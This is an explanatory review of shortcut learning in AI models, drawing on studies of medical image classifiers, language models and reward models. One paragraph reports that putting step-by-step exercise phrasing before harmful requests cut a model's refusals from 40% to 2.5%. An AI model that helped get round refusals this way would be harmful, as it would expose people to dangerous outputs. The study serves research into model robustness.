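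They also removed the pictures altogether, several months before the Stanford study, which used newer models and different benchmarks. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a benchmark from *JAMA*, another medical journal. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that text alone was enough to answer most of the *JAMA* questions. High scores without pictures are not a failing on those questions, because models are meant to use the written case.

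A subset of 175 NEJM questions gives stronger evidence, because clinicians had agreed that these could not be answered without the picture. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the picture and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the picture because it usually refused to answer, which is the desired behavior.

### Changing the options

To find out where GPT-5's extra 18 points on those questions came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options, a few at a time, with options from unrelated questions. Without the picture, GPT-5's accuracy fell steadily and reached exactly 20% once all four wrong options were new. With the picture, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected when the wrong options become less plausible.

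Accuracy without pictures fell when the options were replaced, which suggests that the original options had revealed the answer. Question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, and a model can exploit the resemblance. It may also have seen the whole question before. New options remove both shortcuts.

The effect of reordering the options is less certain. Without the picture, reordering lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 37.7% to 32.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost similar amounts. The paper reports that all models declined, but o4-mini's score didn't change. GPT-5's loss was ten questions out of 175, which is small enough to be partly chance. With the picture, its accuracy rose slightly, so there is little evidence here that the order of the options matters much when a model has the picture it needs.

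Delaunay's 2026 results agree, for small models working with text. Shuffling the options changed 9.8% of answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 2.9% from a larger model by the same maker, and at most 1.3% from each of the other models tested.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested four newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max) on other irrelevant changes by varying how medical cases were told. All four were equally consistent in recognising which cases were urgent. But in 5 of 40 cases with contradictions added, GPT-5 alone abandoned a judgment it had previously got right. Such a reversal shows that a model is unstable, but it would show that the model had learned a misleading correlation only if the answer moved in the direction a particular cue predicts.

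### Sentence patterns and subject areas

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models use grammatical patterns as a cue to a question's topic. If questions about geography usually share one sequence of parts of speech (say, adverb, verb, name, verb), a model might associate that sequence with geography and pay less attention to the words.

Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern, with a pattern from another subject area, and with the usual pattern but with key words replaced by their opposites.

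| OLMo 2 model | Usual pattern | Another area's pattern | Usual pattern, opposite words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The models depended heavily on the grammatical pattern, and being larger didn't help. But the pattern was also the main sign of which kind of fact Shaib and colleagues wanted, because they avoided other hints by writing every sentence as a vague statement that two things were associated. Like the versions of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird, the experiment shows what a model can learn from a perfect correlation, not how often such correlations occur. The models didn't rely on grammar alone, since their accuracy was 24% or less when random words filled the usual pattern.

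To test models as released, Shaib and colleagues used instruction templates from a public training collection. For tweets labelled by sentiment, accuracy on reworded templates fell from 85% on familiar ones to 48% on unfamiliar ones for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. The problem is that they couldn't see the exact pairings used in training, so they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model will tend to do worse on rewordings of questions it has just got wrong, whatever the reason.

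The study describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because those models may have been trained on the collection. The abstract lists Llama 4 Maverick among the models with the problem, but the results section attributes its behaviour to memorisation. The study includes no reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, so its findings may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

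In the security test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers put a phrase typical of step-by-step exercises before each request, it refused 2.5%. Phrases from mathematics exercises had mixed effects, and in one version refusals rose to 78.5%. The phrasing clearly affects whether this model refuses, but the varied results don't establish that grammar is the reason.

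Rewording can also expose memorisation. *SPENCE* (2026) rephrased questions that models turn into database queries. On Spider, a popular benchmark from 2018, the rewordings furthest from the original grammar lowered every model's score by more than 10 to 15 percentage points. Mild rewordings also lowered scores on Spider, but had little effect on SParC, a related benchmark. The researchers suspect that Spider's questions were in the models' training data, which would explain this difference, although distant rewordings may also be harder to understand.

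### Confident false statements

A model can also use a shortcut to fill in a fact it hasn't learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. With an adjustable probability $\rho$, a person's attribute was the one tied to their surname; otherwise it was random. They trained small language models on half of the people and held others out of training.

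When $\rho$ is 0.9, a model can correctly guess an attribute from the surname about nine times in ten, even for a person it has never encountered. Its wrong guesses rest on the same evidence as its right ones, so it will be just as confident in them. Many methods for catching false statements look for signs of uncertainty, which these wrong guesses don't show. Every method the researchers tried worked worse as $\rho$ rose, including classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

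Training the models to say "I don't know" about strangers also worked less well when the correlation was strong. Larger models did no better, but the models tested had only 100 million to 1 billion parameters, so Wang and colleagues' description of the problem as immune to scaling is too strong.

The researchers then asked GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Since nobody knows the correlations in those models' training data, they measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. The models answered more confidently and consistently when this overlap was greater. The researchers also tested methods of detecting false answers on the two smaller models, and most of the methods barely beat chance when the overlap was greatest.

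This fits the experiment with surnames but is weaker evidence. Names that share many articles are often truly related, and being close to the truth may be enough to make a wrong answer hard to detect. The researchers observed the overlap but didn't vary it, so they can't separate these explanations.

### Models that grade other models

Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a network trained on people's preferences to score answers. If people preferred the longer answer in most of its training examples, a reward model could do well by scoring answers by length, and a chat model trained on those scores would learn to write needlessly long answers. The same could happen with headings or bullet points.

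Demonstrating such a shortcut takes two steps, which *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) separates. The system first uses a language model to propose surface patterns, written as small programs, and checks which ones are associated with a particular label in the data. It then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while keeping the meaning, and measures whether the trained classifier's output changes.

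Classifiers often, but not always, used the patterns found in the data. Of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar network, on six. These included the word overlap and negation cues known since 2018 and 2019, so older networks trained on this older dataset still learn the known shortcuts. In a test on sentiment, the classifier relied on none of the patterns the system had found.

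Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first step to RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models, and found spurious correlations. They didn't apply the second step to a reward model, so their result shows that such a model could find shortcuts in this kind of data, but not whether any model uses them.

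## Hospital data: shortcuts in medical models

Medical images come from routine care, where sick and healthy people are handled differently, so diagnoses become linked to cues other than the disease itself. A patient too unstable to reach the radiology department gets an X-ray in bed from a portable machine. Patients with suspicious moles often go to a cancer clinic with its own cameras. Treatment may also begin before the scan and be visible in it.

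The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of two clinics, one for cancer and one for general dermatology. They use different cameras, and the cancer clinic's photographs often include a ruler, which staff use to track a tumour's growth. A network trained on both sets can learn to associate rulers with cancer, but may then be used on photographs that patients take of their moles with a phone and no ruler.

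Hospital data also allow external validation, which means testing a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. A model that relies on one hospital's practices should do worse where those practices differ. But a model can also do worse for other reasons, so a drop in performance alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. According to labels taken from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

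They trained a standard convolutional network on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. The scores below are AUCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the disease above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
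|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The 0.931 stands out, but the network trained on both sources was no better within either hospital than the network trained on that hospital alone. Its advantage came from comparisons between the hospitals. About 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others came from Mount Sinai. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image is right whenever the pneumonia image comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. If both come from the same hospital, the rule gives a tie, which counts as half. Its AUC is therefore

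$$0.91 \times 0.80 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.91 \times 0.20 + 0.09 \times 0.80) \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

The network trained on pooled data scored 0.931 internally and 0.815 in Indiana, which was still the best score any of the three networks achieved there. Pooling the data inflated the internal score more than it harmed the network's ability to generalise. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

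Zech and colleagues built five datasets to isolate the effect of the hospital cue. Every dataset had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
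| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When knowing the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, the network did equally well on internal and external tests. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network did on internal tests, so it must have been using the hospital. The decline in Indiana is less certain, partly because of the 39 images and partly because the lopsided datasets took nearly all their pneumonia cases from one hospital, which gave the network less variety to learn from.

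A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have helped much, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the inpatient wards. The pneumonia rate was 32.8% in the emergency department and 41.1% in the inpatient wards. The departments used scanners from different makers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through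 the images afterwards.

### The tube that treats a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, commonly treated by inserting a drain through the chest wall. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as drained or not.

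The drains appeared in 80% of the cases. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas a treated one is usually harmless, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. (The three scores don't quite fit together. If the researchers had compared both kinds of case with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be the weighted average, about 0.91.)

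This is good evidence of a dangerous gap, but it doesn't prove that the drain caused it. A collapsed lung without a drain may be smaller and harder to see, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expected the labels to be more accurate for the drained cases. The same paper describes gaps that can arise without a shortcut. A hip fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Erasing the drains from the images, or adding drains to images of healthy chests, would have shown whether the model relied on them.

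*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance also fell on the NIH images and on a second collection, CheXpert, when the researchers left out images with drains. So the gap isn't limited to one collection, but leaving out those images also removes the easier cases.

The NIH collection's labels come from written reports, and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that some images taken after treatment carry a positive label. A network that responds to the drain matches the label on these images, even if the lung has already re-expanded.

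External validation could easily miss this shortcut because hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains. Zech and colleagues warned in 2018 that a model relying on such a cue might generalise well to other hospitals but still be of little use. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains, it could miss the cases it was meant to find.

### Covid-19 at new hospitals

In 2020 many researchers trained Covid-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector from 408 positive images in a GitHub collection, mostly cropped from scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. (Kauffmann and colleagues later drew on the same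 two sources for their example.)

The detector did very well on held-out images from those sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative images came from one region and one research team. Those networks also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset. However, the negative Spanish images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different time.

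They checked some rival explanations for the drop:

- **The network was too complex.** An older, smaller network and a simple linear classifier built on fixed features showed the same gap.
- **The task had changed.** Images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of Covid than images of everyone who tests positive. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of the disease.

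Ruling these out makes a shortcut more likely, but other differences between the datasets remain. Editing the images provides better evidence. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of Covid, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect, so the disturbance from pasting can't explain the result. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to be in positive images, also raised the odds.

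The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the markers and image borders, but they also changed how opaque the lungs looked, as Covid does. So the data contained real signs of Covid that a network could learn alongside the shortcuts.

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can also understate how much a model relies on shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is linked to Covid in both places, a model that uses it will keep its accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detector's performance came from signs of the disease. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they didn't test how much of the half of that performance that remained at new hospitals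 depended on cues like these.

Careful collection can remove some of these cues. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained classifiers to respond only to particular image properties, such as sharpness and contrast, and checked whether those properties alone separated Covid images from the rest. The properties were enough in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three collections may still contain shortcuts based on properties the researchers didn't test.

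### Reading a drop in external validation

Hospitals differ in many ways besides the incidental cues in their images. All of the Indiana X-rays in the pneumonia study were of outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labels were also less strict, because the labelling program counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. A network that had learned only real signs of pneumonia could therefore score differently at the two hospitals. It might even do better at the new hospital if the cases there were clearer and the labels more accurate.

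The passage of time alone can lower a model's performance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) trained a Covid classifier that had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. Collection of the second set continued for almost a year longer, and the patients, the virus and the treatments could all have changed in that time. The two scores are not enough to tell whether any of these changes, or a shortcut, caused the drop.

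To attribute a drop in performance to a cue, researchers have to change only that cue. Zech and colleagues varied how pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals in the training data, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers in individual images. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* and the study of the two sets of Covid patients did not isolate a cue in this way, so they show that performance changed but not why.

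Another option is to keep the same images but change which cases count as positive. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes a test at a hospital trust in Leeds that also counts other kinds of pneumonia as positive. If a supposed Covid detector does better under that definition, it has probably learned to detect pneumonia in general. That would matter to a doctor trying to tell Covid from other pneumonia, though the problem wouldn't come from the hospital's cameras or markers.

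### Age, sex and race

Networks can estimate a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray. If a disease is more common in one group in the training data, a network can improve its average score by raising its estimate of the disease's probability for everyone in that group and lowering it for everyone else. This causes more false alarms in the first group and more missed cases in the others.

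In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared how strongly models encoded demographic traits with how unequal their errors were between groups. They tested models in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, both on data like the training data and at new sites. The radiology tests used six chest X-ray datasets from around the world.

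The models used demographic shortcuts. Existing correction methods narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the model that was fairest on that data was often not the fairest elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better at new sites. One plausible reason is that a correction tuned to one hospital balances errors for that hospital's mix of patients, and the errors become unbalanced when the mix changes. A hospital that buys a corrected model therefore needs to measure error rates by group on its own patients.

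Foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data, then used for many tasks) also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients across five public datasets. These gaps were larger than those of board-certified radiologists, and the model encoded far more demographic information than the radiologists could perceive.

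That comparison makes it harder to blame the gaps on difficult cases, since the radiologists would have struggled with those too. It still doesn't show that the model used the demographic information, because a model can encode a trait without relying on it, as Stojnić and colleagues found with camera traces. Groups can also differ in the type and severity of their diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* partly addresses this by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels.

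### Signatures of machines and laboratories

In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether hospitals can avoid the problems that different equipment might cause by all using the same model of scanner. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue, which absorbs the light and emits ultrasound that the device turns into a picture of blood and its oxygen content. The researchers compared four devices of one commercial model and found differences in noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors.

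They then used images from two of the devices, covering 295 people, 153 of whom had narrowed leg arteries (peripheral artery disease). They corrected the known faults as well as they could. A network still identified the device perfectly (AUC 1.0). With patches of 3 by 3 millimetres and all the laser wavelengths, it reached 0.98. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

The original data contained little link between device and disease, so the researchers created links of different strengths by choosing which images to train on. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, $\varphi$, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device perfectly predicts the disease. If half the people are patients and each device images half the people, a $\varphi$ of 0.5 means that one device images 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people.

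With $\varphi$ at 0, the disease classifier was about equally accurate on both devices. At −0.5, it classified too many people as ill on one device and too many as healthy on the other. Its AUC also fell steadily as the researchers weakened or reversed the link between device and disease in the test data. Bias was already visible at 0.25, which corresponds to a split of 62.5% and 37.5%. At the extremes, the classifier's output depended only on the device. Heatmaps showed the network's focus moving from the tissue to areas above the skin, where only noise appears.

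This is among the best-controlled studies of a medical shortcut, because the images came from the same people and devices throughout and only the selection of training images changed. A transformer showed the same pattern as the convolutional network. The main reservation is that the two devices were different versions of the same device model, one built before its European certification, so two identical units might differ less.

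Pathology has the same problem on a larger scale, since laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In 2025 Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen tested ten public foundation models for pathology and found that all of them strongly encoded the medical centre a slide came from. By their index, biological features outweighed the centre's signature in only one model, and only slightly. The models often confused cancer types with other types from the same centre, as one would expect if the signature affected their answers.

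Jonah Kömen and colleagues extended this work later that year to 20 models and 34 centres. Every model was sensitive to differences between hospitals, though to widely varying degrees, and this sensitivity could cause serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on the models. Correcting the models' features afterwards reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. Broad pretraining had therefore not removed hospital-specific information from these models, much as it had not removed sensitivity to writing from the X-ray model that Kauffmann and colleagues examined.

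### When the cue is medical information

Some cues that look like shortcuts are things a doctor would want a model to use. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) reported a "previously undiscovered Clever Hans effect" in brain scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, one of the most widely used collections in the field. They trained a small network to distinguish 990 scans of 159 patients from 990 scans of 201 healthy people of similar age and sex.

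To find out what the model relied on, they converted scans to pure black and white at three brightness thresholds, which removed tissue texture and left only shapes. They did this with whole-head scans and with skull-stripped scans, in which software had removed everything outside the brain.

| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Original greys | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, low threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
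| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, high threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

Removing all the texture from skull-stripped scans lowered accuracy by at most a few points. The network was evidently using shape and volume, and its heatmaps concentrated on the edge of the brain.

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume, especially that of the hippocampus, as a marker for it. A network that relies on volume is therefore using an effect of the disease. This isn't Clever Hans behaviour in the usual sense, though it may disappoint researchers who hoped the network would find subtler changes in the tissue.

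The artificial edge left by skull-stripping is a better candidate for a shortcut, since the software might produce different edges for patients and healthy people. The study doesn't separate this edge from the brain's real shape. Whole-head scans at the high threshold also gave about two-thirds of the improvement without any stripping, so removing distracting detail may explain much of the gain. Repeating the experiment with brain outlines from different software would help show whether the edge is a shortcut.

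Distinguishing information from a shortcut requires medical knowledge about why the cue accompanies the disease. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend establishing the causal relationship between images and their labels before building a model. Brain shrinkage is caused by the disease and will accompany it at any hospital, whereas a ruler is in the image because a clinic chose to use one, and another clinic may not.

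A stable cue isn't always acceptable, though. A chest drain accompanies a collapsed lung almost everywhere, but only after somebody has made the diagnosis. Similarly, the use of a portable scanner is a real sign that a patient is very ill. A model that uses this cue may predict pneumonia better, but its prediction partly repeats a judgement the staff have already made. Whether such a cue is acceptable depends on when the model is used and what its user already knows.

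Age and sex are also legitimate clues in some uses, because many diseases are more common in some groups. They become irrelevant once the record shows whether the patient has the disease. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, whether hospital discharge summaries showed that patients had any of 16 diseases, such as diabetes or asthma. They asked each question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, with hypertension the highest.

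The design isolates the effect of the word, which most hospital studies can't do. It doesn't fully explain the result, because models this small might also change their answers after other trivial edits. A control with a neutral word would show how often that happens. The researchers used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates don't carry over to leading models, but they cite earlier work in which changing a patient's gender or race affected how GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in 37% of cases.

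Their remedy adjusts the model's answer based on how its preference changes from layer to layer, without needing information about the cue. It reduced the share of answers that changed from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes, so more than a third of the hypertension answers still depended on the gender word. Over the whole test, it corrected 17.7% of wrong answers and made 1.3% of right ones wrong.

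### Auditing the data before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that looks for likely shortcuts in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how it scores each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the scan, on two quantities:

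- **Utility** is how much knowing the attribute tells you about the label.
- **Detectability** is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or table itself.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it has both detectability and utility. The photoacoustic devices had very high detectability in every experiment, but the classifier was biased only when the selection of training data also gave them utility. A hospital's name could predict the disease perfectly without biasing the classifier if nothing in the image revealed the hospital.

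A standard measure of utility is mutual information. For an attribute $A$ and a label $Y$, it is

$$I(A;Y) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

which is zero when the two are unrelated. The numbers can look deceptively small. In the pneumonia experiment with rates of 9% at one hospital and 1% at the other, knowing the hospital gives only 0.028 bits of information, because pneumonia is rare and most images are negative either way. Yet that link raised the internal AUC from 0.739 to as much as 0.860.

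Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool to ISIC 2019, the collection of skin photographs in which Anders and colleagues had studied coloured plasters. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
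| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height and width matter because they depend on the camera, which varies between clinics. A network could still recover the original dimensions after the researchers had cropped and resized every picture to the same size. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three riskiest attributes. The zero for skin colour means only that it doesn't predict malignancy in this collection. A network could still be less accurate on darker skin if it had been trained on few examples of it.

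To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial, fully detectable attribute to the data and varied its utility. When its utility was similar to that of the riskiest real attributes, a model's AUC could fall by about 0.2 once the link between the attribute and the label broke. This is roughly a worst case, since a real model may not rely on the attribute that heavily.

They also audited medical notes that experts had labelled for stigmatising language. The clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex for two of the three tasks. Race and sex may still matter, because specialty can stand in for them. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

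The evidence that these two quantities predict real shortcuts comes mainly from *Data AUDIT* (2023), a paper on an earlier version of the tool. The researchers planted nearly invisible marks in medical images, trained hundreds of models, and compared each model's answers on images that were identical except for the marks. The audit reliably identified the marks that biased the models.

Developers have some control over which cues a model uses, as the repairs that worked on Waterbirds and CelebA show. Mathias Unberath, a co-developer of G-AUDIT, overstated the problem when he told The Jerusalem Post that they have "zero control over what the model uses". But most of those repairs require someone to identify the cue first, and an audit can suggest candidates.

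Drenkow and colleagues' tool can find a shortcut only if somebody has recorded the attribute involved. They suggest that it would have found the chest drains automatically, but the NIH collection didn't list drains until Oakden-Rayner labelled them by hand. The reversed greys at Mount Sinai would have shown up only if the records included the scanner.

The audit also can't show whether a flagged attribute is a shortcut. When the task was to predict deaths from intensive care records, highly detectable attributes included a missing temperature reading and ventilator use. Ventilator use is sensible evidence of risk for patients already under treatment, but in a model meant to help decide who needs a ventilator, it would be as misleading as the drain.

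## Evidence from use, and what would justify reliance where errors are costly

Klaus-Robert Müller, a TU Berlin professor who co-wrote the 2019 study, suggested in that year's press release that about half of the AI systems then in use might rely on Clever Hans strategies. This was a conjecture, because the study had examined a handful of research models. No published survey seems to have tested a representative sample of products since.

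A survey would also need a definition of shortcut learning. If it counts cases like the aeroplane network, which gained a little confidence from its padded border, an estimate of half may be too low. If it counts only systems whose error rate in actual use rises noticeably because of a misleading cue, the share could be much smaller.

### Failures in products on sale

Incident records are little help in detecting shortcut learning. In *More than Algorithms*, David Lyell and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of safety events involving machine learning devices. Most of the events involved problems with the data going into the device. Such reports describe single events, and a missed cancer looks the same whether the software followed a misleading cue or the tumour was just hard to see. Telling these causes apart requires comparing many patients.

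Researchers have made that comparison for a few products. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) tested a skin cancer network already on sale in Europe on pictures of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without the ink that surgeons use to mark skin. The network correctly cleared 84.1% of the moles without ink but only 45.8% with it, so false alarms rose from about 17 to about 58. Because the lesions were the same, the ink must have caused the difference.

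The other case is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sold by the hospital software company Epic. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) checked its scores at the University of Michigan's hospital. The AUC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but fell to about the level of guessing when the researchers also excluded scores from after doctors had begun to act on their own suspicions. Much of the system's apparent skill had come from the doctors' actions, much as a chest drain reveals a collapsed lung. Epic's model was a simple statistical one, so this isn't evidence about deep networks, and the company has since revised it.

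Both findings come from researchers who tested a product and did not trace any injury to a shortcut. There are few public reports of shortcut failures in deployed systems, but they are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because few people outside the companies can check for them.

### A randomised trial in Swedish breast screening

A system can also do well in use without anyone having shown that it is free of shortcuts. The strongest example is the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

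In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial's researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to an AI group. In the AI group, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Software marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether a second radiologist also read it.

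The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts in the first row.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
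| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as "not worse" if the upper limit was no higher than 1.20, so the trial narrowly passed. It did not show that AI lowered the rate, since the confidence interval runs from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics don't establish that AI caused the difference.

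The evidence for the gain in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031). The percentages work out to about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without, which matches the 29% increase that Lund University reports. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The trial is useful for detecting shortcuts because women in both groups came from the same screening programme. If the software had relied on a misleading cue so heavily that it and the radiologists together missed many more cancers, there should have been more interval cancers in the group screened with it. The trial would not reveal a shortcut that worked throughout the programme, or one whose errors the radiologists corrected.

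### Other hospitals and later versions

Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists the trial's limitations in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, and it recorded no data on race or ethnicity. The hospital studies give reasons to take the limitation to one machine type seriously.

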